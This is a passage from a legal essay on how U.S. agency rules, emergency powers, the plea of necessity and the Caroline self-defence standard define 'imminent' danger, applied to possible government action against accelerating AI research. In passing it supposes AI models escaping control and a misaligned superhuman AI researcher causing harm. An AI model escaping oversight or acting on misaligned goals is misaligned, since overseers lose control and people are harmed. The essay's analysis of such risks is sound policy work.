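The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has an even more broadly worded rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Imminent hazard to the public health* (21 CFR 2.5, 1977). A hazard is imminent if a product or practice poses a significant threat that the agency should correct immediately and should not let continue during a hearing. FDA may make this finding at "any point in the chain of events" that could end in harm, without waiting for the final injury. According to FindLaw's copy of the regulation, the Commissioner must also consider how many injuries to expect and how severe and lasting they would be.

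In 1971, EPA had used almost the same sentence about a chain of events when explaining its decision on aldrin and dieldrin. The Tan Sheet's *FDA "imminent hazard" criteria* reported that FDA proposed revoking its rule in 1979 and again in 1996, but kept it because "imminent hazard" appears in several parts of food and drug law and people needed guidance on its meaning.

The rule relaxes only the timing of the finding, so it fits AI less well than its literal wording suggests. Training a model, or using one model to design the next, is an early event in a chain that could end in an attack, and the rule allows action at the first event in such a chain. But FDA still has to identify a product or practice and show that it poses a significant threat, and being allowed to act early does not make the later events less speculative.

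The best-known use of this kind of power was against the diabetes drug phenformin. In 1977 Joseph Califano, then the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare, ordered it off the general market because it could cause lactic acidosis, an often fatal build-up of acid in the blood. A federal court upheld the order in *Forsham v. Califano* (1977). Patients had already died, so the case only weakly supports acting against a danger that has no victims yet.

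### How gravity lowers the probability required

Two decisions from the 1970s are the usual authority for acting on a small chance of very grave harm. Both concern statutory provisions that required only that something "endanger" health and did not contain the word "imminent". The First Circuit acknowledged this difference in *Mallinckrodt*. Neither case therefore shows how probable a harm must be under an imminence test.

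The earlier case concerned the Reserve Mining Company, which processed iron ore at Silver Bay, Minnesota, and dumped the waste into Lake Superior. The waste contained asbestos-like fibres, and Duluth and other towns drew their drinking water from the lake. A trial judge ordered the company to stop. In 1974 a panel of the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, put that order on hold because the plaintiffs had not shown a demonstrable hazard (Environmental Law Reporter 1974). The next year the full court took a different view of the evidence and found a potential threat to public health grave enough to require abatement (Eighth Circuit 1975). It thought there was reasonable concern because the theory that swallowing the fibres causes cancer was medically acceptable, though unproved.

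But the court did not close the plant. Because the risk was somewhat remote, it gave the company a reasonable time to stop the dumping. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Reserve Mining Company v. Lord* (1976) describes the discharges as a "demonstrable, though not imminent, nuisance", and reports that the court directed the Army Corps of Engineers to supply the affected towns with safe water. The people drinking the water needed that protection long before the dumping ended. According to Resources' *Another Round in the Taconite Dispute*, a later order set a closing date of July 7, 1977 unless the company found a site on land for the waste.

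The D.C. Circuit set out the reasoning more generally in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976). EPA wanted to reduce the lead in petrol, and the manufacturers argued that it first had to prove actual harm, or at least probable harm. The court rejected both arguments by five votes to four. It held that danger has two "reciprocal elements", probability and severity, so a less likely harm can endanger the public as much as a more likely one if it is more severe. On this reasoning, a 1% chance of 10,000 poisonings is roughly as serious as a 10% chance of 1,000.

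EPA could not say how much illness came from petrol alone, because people also took in lead from food, some children ate flakes of old paint, and lead in the blood is the same whatever its source. The court let EPA consider what petrol added to the total. It also treated the decision that a risk was "significant" as partly a policy judgment, which scientific facts could inform but not settle. Like the judges in the Minnesota case, it was reviewing a gradual remedy, a five-year reduction to an average of half a gram of lead per gallon.

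Multiplying probability by severity could let the government justify almost any order by imagining a terrible enough outcome. If someone warns that AI could kill everyone, for example, even a tiny probability gives a large product.

The Supreme Court set a lower limit on the risk that OSHA, the workplace-safety agency, could regulate in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), usually called the Benzene case. OSHA had cut the permitted level of benzene in workplace air from ten parts per million to one. Benzene causes leukaemia at high exposures, and OSHA assumed that no exposure was safe. A plurality of the justices held that OSHA must first show that the existing level more likely than not posed a significant risk. Justice Stevens wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water would clearly not be significant, but a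 one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly inhaling petrol vapour might well be.

Stevens allowed an agency to use cautious assumptions as long as reputable scientists supported them, and he did not demand certainty or an exact figure. In 1987 OSHA reissued the limit of one part per million, this time with numerical estimates of leukaemia deaths. The Benzene decision had delayed the rule by years, during which employers could lawfully expose workers to the old level, and critics can fairly fault it for that.

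The Benzene case interprets the workplace-safety statute and does not automatically govern other laws. When Mallinckrodt cited one of the case's concurring opinions, the First Circuit replied that the opinion concerned judicial review of agency rules, not lawsuits over endangerment. A new agency writing general rules for AI would be closer to OSHA's position than to Livingston's. A court would probably ask the agency what the risk is now, how large it is, and which experts support the estimate.

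### The emergency order against DCPA

On August 6, 2024, EPA suspended every registration of DCPA (brand name Dacthal), a weedkiller that farmers used on crops such as broccoli and onions. EPA (2024) announced that this was its first emergency action of this type in almost 40 years. An emergency order takes effect before the ordinary hearing is complete, and EPA issued this one before any hearing.

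The order in the Federal Register (2024) describes a study of pregnant rats in which 1 milligram of DCPA per kilogram of body weight per day disrupted thyroid hormones in the fetuses. Ten times that dose had no adverse thyroid effect on the mothers. In humans, such disruption before birth can impair brain development and lower IQ for life, and a pregnant farmworker could harm her child without feeling anything herself. EPA estimated that people handling DCPA could receive up to 2.42 milligrams per kilogram per day, more than twice the dose that affected the rat fetuses.

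EPA then calculated a margin of safety for each kind of work by dividing the dose that had no effect on the fetuses, 0.1 milligrams, by the dose a worker would receive. It wanted a margin of at least 100, a factor of ten for differences between rats and people times another ten for differences among people. For workers entering a field on the day of spraying, the margins ran from 0.08 to 5.6. A margin of 0.08 means a dose of 1.25 milligrams, again above the level that had caused changes in the fetuses. Even with the best available protective equipment or machinery, 37 of the 39 handling tasks that EPA examined had margins below 100. Drifting spray could also be a concern more than 300 feet from the edge of a field.

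Under the legal test, EPA weighed the risks of continued use against the benefits over two periods. It found an imminent hazard because the risks outweighed the benefits over the time a cancellation hearing would take, which it assumed was at least 18 months. It found an emergency because the risks outweighed the benefits even over the roughly four months a suspension hearing would take. The four-month measure comes from *Dow Chemical v. Blum* (1979), in which a federal trial court compared an emergency suspension to a temporary restraining order, which a judge may issue before hearing a request for a preliminary injunction.

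EPA estimated that growers of crops such as bok choy and kale could lose up to 20% of their gross revenue under the order, but it expected little effect on shoppers. AMVAC, the only manufacturer, had already voluntarily stopped selling the product. EPA gave this little weight because the company could resume sales at any time, the promise was unenforceable, and farmers still held old stock. A court might reason similarly about an AI developer's voluntary pause, especially if customers already had copies of the model.

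EPA had signs by 1999 that DCPA affected the thyroid in rats, and it demanded further studies in 2013. AMVAC submitted the decisive study in August 2022, after EPA had started proceedings to suspend the main product for missing data. EPA published its exposure assessment in May 2023 and spent about another year discussing restrictions with the company. AMVAC could reasonably ask why EPA, after so many years, could not wait four more months. EPA answered that farmers used DCPA all year, so more pregnant women would probably be exposed during those months. A long-standing danger can therefore still be imminent if it is likely to harm more people while the agency holds its hearing.

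### What research speed has in common with a chemical

EPA could connect DCPA to an injury because it had a known substance, a known route of exposure, and data on the effects of different doses. METR measured how fast Anthropic's capabilities were growing, which establishes none of the three. The closest equivalent of the substance would be a particular model. The exposure route would be the model's release, theft, misuse or escape from control, and the dose data would relate its capabilities to the injuries they cause.

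The best case for treating the trend as a present risk starts with *Mallinckrodt*, where the evidence was much thinner than for DCPA. Livingston could not say for certain that the river had a problem, but the court still made the company pay to find out. The mercury was already changing form and becoming more concentrated at each step of the food chain. Similarly, AI models already help to build their successors, and the effect may grow with each generation. AI developers also hold much of the missing evidence, much as Mallinckrodt could have studied the river but made only minimal efforts to do so. Under *Ethyl*, a graver harm needs less probability, and the harms that people fear from advanced AI are far graver than lead poisoning. If the law required dose data, it could never prevent the first disaster from a new technology, because the data would come only from victims.

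The best reply is that scientists in these cases already knew the kind of harm they were predicting. Lead and methylmercury had poisoned people, asbestos had killed workers who inhaled it, and benzene had caused leukaemia. The open question was usually whether smaller doses or a different route of exposure would do the same, so experts were reasoning from injuries that had occurred. People forecasting self-accelerating AI have no such injury to reason from, and must extrapolate from today's systems to more capable ones that nobody has observed. And if a chemical company began inventing new compounds twice as fast, EPA might want more inspectors, but it could not suspend the company's products for that reason.

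This reply seems right about a shutdown. It is less convincing against an order to investigate, such as a requirement to fund independent tests or give a regulator unredacted data, because uncertainty is the reason for such an order. Even so, the agency would need a statute that covers AI and an explanation of how the acceleration could lead to injury. The trial judge in Maine refused to infer endangerment from contaminated mud alone, and the link to injury is less direct for a graph of rising benchmark scores.

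An agency would have a better case if it began with a particular model that finds dangerous software flaws or gives useful help with a biological weapon. It could then name the product, explain how the harm would reach victims and perhaps test how the danger grows with capability. The speed of progress would matter because proceedings take time. DCPA would be the same chemical after an 18-month hearing, but an AI company would probably have replaced its model by then. If progress continued at 1.9 times the earlier pace, which is METR's main estimate, those 18 months would bring as much progress as about 34 months at the old rate. An order limited to the model named in the complaint could be obsolete before the hearing ended, so a drafter who wants to use the pesticide test should also cover the developer's continuing practice, as FDA's rule does with the words "product or practice".

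## Declared emergencies and the plea of necessity

EPA suspended DCPA under an ordinary statute, and the manufacturer could still ask for a hearing. Governments sometimes claim a right to go further and set the ordinary law aside. A government may declare an emergency at home, which can let it suspend some rights or use powers that it normally lacks. It may also plead necessity to excuse breaking an international duty. International law requires an actual or imminent danger for a declared emergency and an imminent one for a plea of necessity, but the main American emergency statutes don't require the danger to be actual or imminent.

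### When treaties let a state suspend rights

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR) is a United Nations treaty, and the European Convention on Human Rights covers most of Europe. Both allow a state to *derogate*, or temporarily suspend some rights. Under Article 4 of the ICCPR, which Media Defence's *The Derogation Process under International Law* reproduces, an emergency must threaten "the life of the nation" and the state must officially proclaim it. The state may then suspend rights only as far as the situation strictly requires. Article 15 of the European Convention is much the same but also mentions war.

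Neither article contains the word "imminent"; later interpreters introduced it. In the *Greek case* (1969), the European Commission of Human Rights, which then examined complaints under the Convention, considered the emergency that a group of colonels declared after seizing power in 1967. It held that an emergency must be actual or imminent and must threaten the organised life of the whole nation. The danger must also be so exceptional that the restrictions the Convention allows in normal times would plainly be inadequate. The Commission found no such emergency in Greece.

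The United Nations' *Siracusa Principles on the Limitation and Derogation of Provisions* (1984), an influential but non-binding guide to the ICCPR, also requires an actual or imminent danger. It adds that a state may not impose a measure "merely because of an apprehension of potential danger". Anyone opposing the declaration of an emergency over AI would probably cite that sentence first.

European judges usually defer to a government that says it faces an emergency. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2023), the court has accepted emergencies declared over terrorism in Northern Ireland and the 2016 coup attempt in Turkey. But it rejected one that Armenia declared over post-election protests in its capital, because the government had not shown that the protests threatened the life of the nation.

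Most orders against an AI developer would not require a derogation. The Human Rights Committee's *General Comment 29, States of Emergency (article 4)* (2001) advises that ordinary restrictions on rights such as free movement are generally enough even in a natural catastrophe or a major industrial accident. The ICCPR has no general right to property, and the European property clause lets states control the use of property in the general interest. A government with a suitable statute could therefore order a company to stop training a model without declaring an emergency. It would need to derogate to detain the company's researchers without charge.

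### An emergency before any attack

The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009) concerned an emergency that Britain declared before al-Qaeda had attacked it. Two months after the attacks of September 11, 2001, Britain derogated from the right to liberty so that it could detain foreign terrorism suspects whom it could not deport because they might face torture abroad. Eleven of the sixteen detainees took their case to the court, and some of them had spent more than three years in custody.

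The detainees argued that the emergency was neither actual nor imminent, but the court disagreed. It found that British officials had good reason to fear an imminent attack because one might come without warning at any time, and that a state does not have to "wait for disaster to strike". The court judged their fear mainly by what they knew in 2001, although it added that the London bombings of July 2005 had shown the danger to be very real. It also declined to require that an emergency be temporary, since the one in Northern Ireland had lasted for many years.

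Britain still lost because the detentions were disproportionate. The House of Lords, then its highest court, had reached that conclusion in 2004, although it accepted the emergency by eight votes to one, and the Strasbourg court agreed. The government had taken power to detain only foreigners, even though British citizens also posed a threat. The measure therefore left much of the danger in place and put an unjustified burden on one group.

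The judgment helps a government that fears a sudden event but can't name the date. "Imminent" here meant that an attack could happen on any day, because a group with the will and the means to kill thousands already existed. This is a form of risk imminence. METR's finding, by contrast, is about a trend. If no AI system can yet do the harm that a government fears, the harm can't happen tomorrow, however fast researchers are approaching that capability.

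The reason Britain lost could also matter if a government halted AI research. Suppose it stopped only Anthropic's research, because only Anthropic had let outsiders measure its acceleration. If other companies had equally dangerous systems, the order would leave most of the danger in place. Judges would protect a company's business less strictly than a prisoner's liberty, but they could still ask why the government had singled it out.

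Officials may also use emergency powers for new purposes. The European Court of Human Rights' *Article 15* case updates include *Domenjoud v. France* (2024), in which French officials had used emergency legislation after terrorist attacks to impose home curfews on people they suspected of violence during a climate summit.

### American emergencies without imminence

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 lets an American president declare a national emergency but does not define one. A declaration gives the president access to more than a hundred powers in other statutes. The most important of these statutes for technology is probably the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977. It requires an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. It sets no limit on how far in the future the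 harm may be. President Carter used it in November 1979 to freeze Iranian assets during the hostage crisis, and his successors have kept that emergency in effect for more than 45 years.

Presidents have declared emergencies over trends. In August 2023 President Biden declared one over China's advances in sensitive technologies with military uses, including AI, and used it to restrict American investment there. He did not have to identify an expected attack. In April 2025 President Trump declared one over trade deficits, citing growth of more than 40% in the goods deficit over five years. A president could similarly cite METR's estimate to support an emergency declaration.

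Some of the limits are procedural. The president must name the statutory powers he or she intends to use, publish the declaration and renew it every year. Congress can end an emergency by joint resolution, but the president can veto it. In 2019 Congress voted to end President Trump's emergency over the border with Mexico, but he vetoed the resolution and Congress failed to override the veto.

IEEPA's wording is a more serious obstacle to an AI order. Anthropic does its research in the United States, so the speed of that research is hard to describe as a foreign threat. A foreign government's theft of its models would fit the statute much more easily. The president may also regulate only property in which a foreign country or national has an interest, and may not use IEEPA to restrict the exchange of "informational materials". Federal judges relied on that exception in 2020 when they blocked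 restrictions on TikTok. A developer that wanted to publish a model's weights could argue that the weights are informational materials too, although the exception doesn't cover some export-controlled material.

Courts can also limit what a president does with a valid emergency, as the U.S. Supreme Court did in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). President Trump had declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and then imposed tariffs, relying on IEEPA's power to "regulate" imports. The Court ruled against him six to three (Hickey, *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump's Emergency Power Tariffs*, 2026), affirming a lower court's ruling against two sets of tariffs (Congressional Research Service, *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers*, 2026). It held that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs, which The Regulatory Review's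 *Trade Regulation by Emergency* (2026) calls a narrow but significant holding.

The Court decided only what a president may do after declaring an emergency, not whether trade deficits that had lasted for decades could be one. Three of the six justices in the majority also relied on the principle that Congress must clearly authorize any power of vast economic importance that a president claims. The other three thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough. A president who tried to take control of the AI industry under a few general words in an old law would probably struggle to persuade any of the six.

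The ruling leaves other emergency measures available. The Cato Institute's *IEEPA tariffs and Supreme Court* describes a hypothetical future president who links fossil fuels to foreign adversaries and uses IEEPA to ban imports of petrol cars. It argues that she would have faced no serious legal obstacle if the Court had upheld the tariffs. She might not face one now either, because IEEPA expressly lets a president prohibit imports during a declared emergency. The same would be true of a ban on foreign AI hardware.

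Presidents have even less power when they act without a statute. In 1952, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court held in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* that he had no authority to seize them, although his government expected a stoppage to endanger soldiers in the field. A president who seized a company's data centres because of a forecast would have a weaker factual case than Truman.

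### Breaking a treaty out of necessity

A government might promise in an investment treaty not to seize foreign companies' property, then take over a foreign developer's data centre because it fears the developer's next model. If the developer's home state objects, the government may plead necessity under the conditions in Article 25 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility. The Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, finished the articles in 2001, and international courts generally treat Article 25 as binding custom.

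A government that pleads necessity must show that its act was the only way to protect an essential interest against "a grave and imminent peril". The act must not seriously impair an essential interest of the state to which the government owed the duty, or of the international community as a whole. The plea fails if the treaty rules it out or if the government contributed to the situation. It can never excuse a breach of the most basic norms, such as the ban on aggression, so a government that wants to use force has to rely on self-defence or another justification. A government whose plea succeeds may still have to pay compensation.

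These conditions are strict because the plea can hurt innocent parties. *Beyond Self-Defense and Countermeasures* warns of a high risk of abuse, since a state may plead necessity against another state that had nothing to do with the danger.

The International Court of Justice, the United Nations court for disputes between states, applied an earlier draft of these conditions in the *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* case (1997). Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed in 1977 to build dams and locks on the Danube, but Hungary stopped work on its part in 1989. It feared that a dam at Nagymaros would erode the riverbed and reduce the flow from wells that supplied two-thirds of Budapest's water. It also expected the works upstream, around Gabčíkovo, to spoil the groundwater and wipe out much of the river's wildlife.

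The court readily accepted that the environment was an essential interest. But it held that uncertainty about the dams' effects, however serious, could not by itself establish a peril. "Imminence" meant "immediacy" or "proximity", which goes far beyond possibility. The court then made an exception that lawyers relying on long-range forecasts will want to cite. A long-term peril might be imminent as soon as a state establishes that it is "certain and inevitable", however far off.

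A distant peril can therefore count as imminent. If the family with the buried oil tank could prove that the tank was certain to poison their well in twenty years, the danger would be imminent today. This is more permissive about timing than the last-opportunity reading, which would make the family wait until their last chance to act. But timing still matters because the act must also be the only way to avert the peril. With twenty years left, the family could almost certainly find a way to protect the well without breaking a promise to the neighbours.

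Hungary's plea failed on almost every point. The dangers from the reservoir were long-term and, above all, uncertain. They depended on how much the operators would run the power plant in bursts at peak demand, and the two countries had not yet agreed on the operating rules. Builders had already deepened the riverbed near Budapest by extracting material from it before 1980, so the project could not be the only cause of the danger there. Hungary could also have dumped gravel into the river or purified river water for Budapest, and the court did not accept the higher cost of purification as an excuse. Hungary had also helped to create its predicament by asking to speed up the works early in 1989 and then suspending them three months later.

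Hungary's calls for more research also counted against it. In June 1989 a committee of the Hungarian Academy of Sciences reported that a trustworthy forecast would require at least five years of monitoring after the Gabčíkovo works were complete. The court took this as a sign that Hungary had not identified a definite peril. But in *Mallinckrodt*, the mercury case, the judge issued the order because more research was needed. A government that asks for further study of AI therefore helps its case for an investigation but undermines any later plea of necessity.

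The plea sometimes succeeds when the crisis has already arrived. After Argentina's economy collapsed in 2001, American investors in its gas industry challenged its emergency measures under an investment treaty. The tribunal in *CMS v. Argentina* (2005) rejected necessity, partly because Argentina's own policies had contributed substantially to the crisis. A different tribunal, in *LG&E v. Argentina* (2006), considered the same crisis and excused Argentina for almost seventeen months.

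### Why certainty is the hard part for AI

Four things must happen for a superhuman AI researcher to cause an injury: it arrives, it is misaligned, no one stops it, and it does harm. If an expert gives each step a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones happen, the chance of all four is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%. Few experts are anywhere near that confident, and a 34% chance of no harm is still too large to call the harm certain and inevitable. A 66% chance of catastrophe would more than justify strict regulation, but it would not satisfy the exception in *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros*.

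Better measurements of AI progress would help only a little. Even if METR could prove that the system will arrive, the other three steps would be just as uncertain, and the combined probability would rise from 66% to 73%.

The harm also depends on decisions that people have not yet made. A developer can test a model for longer, restrict who uses it or decide not to release it. The International Court of Justice treated the unsettled operating rules for the Danube power plant as a reason to doubt the peril, and a developer could make the same argument if it has not yet decided how to deploy its model. To show that the harm is "inevitable", a government would have to explain why it expects the developer and everyone else to make the wrong decisions. The word can't mean that no one could prevent the harm, because then a plea of necessity would be pointless.

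A government might reply that no forecast is certain and that the court can't have meant the phrase literally. The International Law Commission's commentary on Article 25 partly supports this, since it accepts some uncertainty about the future if the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly establishes the peril. Nagy (2022), in *Buds to Blossom Later*, asks why the court did not apply the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible damage. The question is fair, because the works would have been changing the river throughout the five years it took Hungary to monitor their effects.

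The precautionary principle is more persuasive when a government regulates companies on its own territory. A government that pleads necessity puts the burden of its precautions on another country, which can reasonably ask for stronger proof. The commentary's softer wording also helps most when everyone accepts that a peril is real and only its details are in doubt, but experts still disagree about whether the peril from advanced AI is real.

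If a country with a large AI industry had subsidised a developer, bought its models and rejected proposals to regulate it, other states would also argue that the country had contributed to the danger. The commentary requires a substantial contribution, so failing to foresee the problem might not defeat the plea, but years of deliberate support would be much harder to defend.

### What courts accepted as proof in climate cases

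Climate change lawsuits have given courts more experience with dangers that are measured as they slowly develop. These cases show how much judges are willing to infer from a trend. They concern a state's duties to protect people, however, so they do not decide when a government may declare an emergency or break a treaty.

In *Teitiota v. New Zealand* (2019), Ioane Teitiota complained that New Zealand had endangered his life by deporting him to Kiribati, a low-lying country in the Pacific. The Human Rights Committee accepted that rising seas were likely to make Kiribati uninhabitable, that life there could become intolerable before the sea covered the islands, and that other countries might then have a duty not to send people back. But it did not find that Teitiota faced a sufficient risk when New Zealand deported him. He had suggested that Kiribati would become uninhabitable in 10 to 15 years,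 which the Committee thought could give Kiribati and other countries time to protect or relocate the population. He also had not shown that the rationed water supply was inadequate or unsafe. Two members dissented, and one of them compared the deportation to forcing a drowning person back onto a sinking ship.

An AI company could use the Committee's reasoning about time, since safety research may also improve before a dangerous system arrives. The argument weakens as AI progress speeds up, because a government can do much more in 15 years than in 18 months.

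In *Neubauer v. Germany* (2021), Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that a 2019 climate law already threatened people's future freedom. The law required Germany to cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 55% from their 1990 level by 2030, but lacked sufficient detail on cuts after 2030. The court relied on the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which summarises climate science for governments, and on an estimate by German government advisers that the country could emit another 6.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from 2020. At the permitted rate, Germany would use up most of this budget by 2030. People would then have to accept drastic restrictions on almost everything they do, because nearly every activity still causes emissions. The court ordered the legislature to set out reductions for the years after 2030.

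The court accepted an uncertain estimate as a reason to plan. It said that when irreversible damage is possible, legislators must consider even mere indications of it, if they are sufficiently reliable. But it considered the budget too uncertain to prove the 2030 target itself unconstitutional, and it refused to find that the state had breached its duty to protect people from climate change.

*Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz v. Switzerland* (2024) raised the issue of timing more directly. An association of more than 2,000 older Swiss women argued that their government was doing too little about climate change, which makes deadly heatwaves more common. Switzerland's highest court had dismissed their case, partly by reasoning that there was still some time before warming reached the Paris Agreement's limits. The European Court of Human Rights was not convinced. It accepted scientific evidence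 that climate change already threatened people's rights, that the threat would grow, and that governments could act against it. It held that Switzerland had violated the right to private and family life, partly because the country had never set a carbon budget or equivalent national limit on emissions.

The court nevertheless rejected the complaints of four women who had also sued as individuals. An individual had to show intense exposure to the effects of climate change and a pressing need for protection, and general statistics about heat and older women were not enough. The court also left Switzerland to choose its own measures, and neither this judgment nor the German one closed any factories.

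Both courts could draw on decades of measurements, a well-understood physical cause and an international scientific consensus, and heatwaves had already killed people. The nearest equivalent for AI is the International AI Safety Report, an expert review that many governments support. It records wide disagreement about how likely people are to lose control of advanced systems.

*Neubauer* is still the most useful of these cases for someone warning about AI, because the court asked how inaction now would limit later choices. Delay on AI uses up the time available to legislate, and a legislature that starts too late will leave its successors with only emergency measures. A court could compare the time a law takes with the time left before a dangerous capability arrives as easily as the German judges checked the carbon budget. But it would first need an arrival date that experts broadly accept,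 and the AI Futures Project's shifting forecasts do not provide one.

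## The Caroline standard and force against a foreign AI project

A plea of necessity cannot excuse aggression, so a government that wants to bomb another country's AI data centre has to justify the strike as self-defence. Lawyers usually start with a sentence Daniel Webster wrote in 1841, as American secretary of state, about the burning of the steamboat Caroline.

### The steamboat and the Charter

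In December 1837, rebels against British rule in Canada held an island in the Niagara River, and American sympathisers used a steamboat called the *Caroline* to supply them. On the night of December 29, a British force crossed to the American shore, drove off the crew, set the boat on fire and sent it towards Niagara Falls. At least one American died. In *Attorney General's speech at the International Institute for Strategic Studies* (2017), the British Attorney General Jeremy Wright acknowledged that the boat was not attacking anyone at the time. The British commander thought that destroying it would cut the rebels off from supplies and keep them from reaching the mainland.

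Webster demanded that Britain show a necessity of self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". He also wanted proof that the raiders could not have warned the people on board, waited for daylight or seized the boat instead. Lord Ashburton, Britain's envoy to Washington in 1842, accepted the principle but insisted that the raid had satisfied it. He also expressed regret that Britain had not apologised sooner, and Webster dropped the complaint without agreeing that the raid had met the test.

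Taken literally, the formula would rule out almost any planned operation, because planning involves deliberation. The *Caroline* is also a weak precedent for striking first, since the rebels were already fighting. Modern lawyers mostly cite it for the broader ideas that force must be necessary and that an expected attack must be imminent.

In Webster's day, states could lawfully go to war for many reasons. Since 1945, Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter has prohibited "the threat or use of force" against another state. The Security Council can still authorise force, and Article 51 preserves the "inherent" right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Some lawyers read "armed attack occurs" to mean that the attack must come first. Others read "inherent" to mean that the Charter kept the older right, which also covers imminent attacks. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the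 International Court of Justice did not decide the question because neither country had raised it.

### How early a state may strike

Mary Ellen O'Connell, an American scholar of international law, takes the strictest view. In the International Bar Association's *Airstrikes on Iran*, she rejects any use of force to pre-empt an attack that has not begun. Her rule's advantage is that outsiders can check whether an attack has occurred, whereas they often can't check a forecast. But the rule could require a country to suffer a nuclear strike before defending itself.

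Most lawyers accept that a state may act against an attack that is about to begin. Terry Gill, an emeritus professor of military law at the University of Amsterdam, defends a fairly flexible version of this rule in the Lieber Institute's *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* (2025). He would allow force if there is clear evidence of an attack in the reasonably near future, the enemy is capable of a serious attack and has taken concrete steps towards it, and nothing short of force would stop it. He argues that without some limit on how far off the attack can be, self-defence would become almost the same as preventive war.

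Michael Schmitt, an American scholar of military law, has defended the last-opportunity reading since 2003. He thinks it absurd to make a state "take the first hit" when it could defend itself by acting earlier. In the Lieber Institute's *Israel's Operation Rising Lion and the Right of Self-Defense* (2025), he argues that the enemy must have the capability to attack and be irrevocably committed to doing so, and that the defender must be about to lose its last chance of an effective defence. If any of these conditions is missing, Schmitt calls the strike preventive and considers it unlawful without Security Council approval.

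Daniel Bethlehem took a similar view in the principles he published in 2012 after discussions with government lawyers from several countries. His factors for judging imminence include the probability and likely scale of the attack, and whether the state will have other chances to stop it with less harm to bystanders. Under his principles, a state need not know where the attack will happen or exactly what form it will take. The United States publicly endorsed this approach in 2016, and Wright adopted it for Britain the following year.

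Bethlehem wrote his principles for attacks by terrorist groups, which often have a record of previous attacks. Wright also said that Britain absolutely did not accept the use of force "to prevent a threat from materialising in the first place". Just Security's *The United Kingdom's "Modern Law of Self-Defence"* criticises his speech for not distinguishing between two very different interpretations of imminence. The criticism is fair, because a last chance to act may come long before the attack. But because of Wright's disclaimer, his speech would still be a poor authority for bombing a data centre where engineers are training a model that does not yet work.

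President George W. Bush's National Security Strategy of 2002 went furthest, arguing that terrorists and hostile states could use weapons of mass destruction without warning, and that the United States should adapt the idea of an imminent threat to their capabilities and objectives. It supported acting even when the time and place of an attack were uncertain. Its best argument is that a government may never see the final preparations for a surprise attack, but most powerful countries could say the same about a rival. A United Nations panel replied in 2004 that a government with good evidence of a more distant threat should take it to the Security Council, which can authorise preventive force.

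### Osirak, Iraq and Iran

In June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, an unfinished nuclear reactor near Baghdad. Israel claimed anticipatory self-defence, but the Security Council unanimously condemned the raid. Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum "Operation Epic Fury and International Law"* (2026) recalls that the United States joined the vote and said that a country's military capacity to destroy another was not a sufficient reason for defensive force. Israel was right that Iraq wanted a bomb, but it is much less clear that this reactor, which was open to international inspectors, would have produced one. After the raid, Iraq expanded a secret uranium enrichment programme, which inspectors uncovered after the 1991 Gulf War. Historians still disagree about whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb or made Iraq try harder to build one.

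The 2003 invasion of Iraq involved a major intelligence failure, though it is not strictly a precedent for preventive self-defence. The United States argued that Iraq had broken a Security Council ceasefire resolution and that this revived an earlier authorisation to use force, but many governments rejected that argument. American investigators later found no stockpiles of the chemical and biological weapons that Washington had described with great confidence. A claim about what a rival's next AI model will be able to do is harder to check than a claim about whether such weapons exist.

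Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites and military leaders on June 13, 2025. In March, the American director of national intelligence had reported that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon, though its stock of enriched uranium was unprecedented for a country without nuclear weapons. The day before the attack, the International Atomic Energy Agency found that Iran was breaching its safeguards obligations and that the agency could not rule out a diversion of nuclear material to weapons. American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet two days after the attack. According to Just Security, Israel claimed an "existential and imminent threat" in its letter to the Security Council but did not expressly invoke self-defence or Article 51.

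Schmitt's analysis shows how much the last-opportunity reading depends on disputed facts. He thought lawyers could plausibly argue either side. Iranian leaders had called for Israel's destruction for decades, and Iran could have assembled a weapon quickly and put it underground, beyond reach. But it had no weapon, so Schmitt had to stretch "capability" to cover a weapon that Iran would probably acquire soon. The planned talks also suggested that force was not yet the last resort. Gill called the strikes much closer to preventive war than to self-defence. Governments were more forgiving. Just Security lists the United States, France and Germany among those that reaffirmed Israel's right to defend itself.

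On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and American officials gave several justifications. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the threat was imminent because Israel was about to strike and Iran would probably retaliate against American bases, a claim that Just Security's *Double Preemption, Imminence, and the U.S. Attack Against Iran* examines. On that logic, a country could make a threat imminent by having an ally provoke it. In its letter to the Security Council, *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026), the United States argued that any analysis of imminence must account for decades of Iranian hostility.

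In April the State Department's legal adviser shifted the emphasis in a memorandum, which the Jewish Virtual Library reproduces as *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026). He wrote that the United States does not rely on imminence, because it was already in an armed conflict with Iran. But he argued in a footnote that the last effective opportunity to stop a nuclear attack by a "rogue regime" would come before it obtains the weapon. This goes further than Schmitt's original test, which requires an existing capability. It is the American statement most useful to someone who wants to justify attacking an unfinished AI system.

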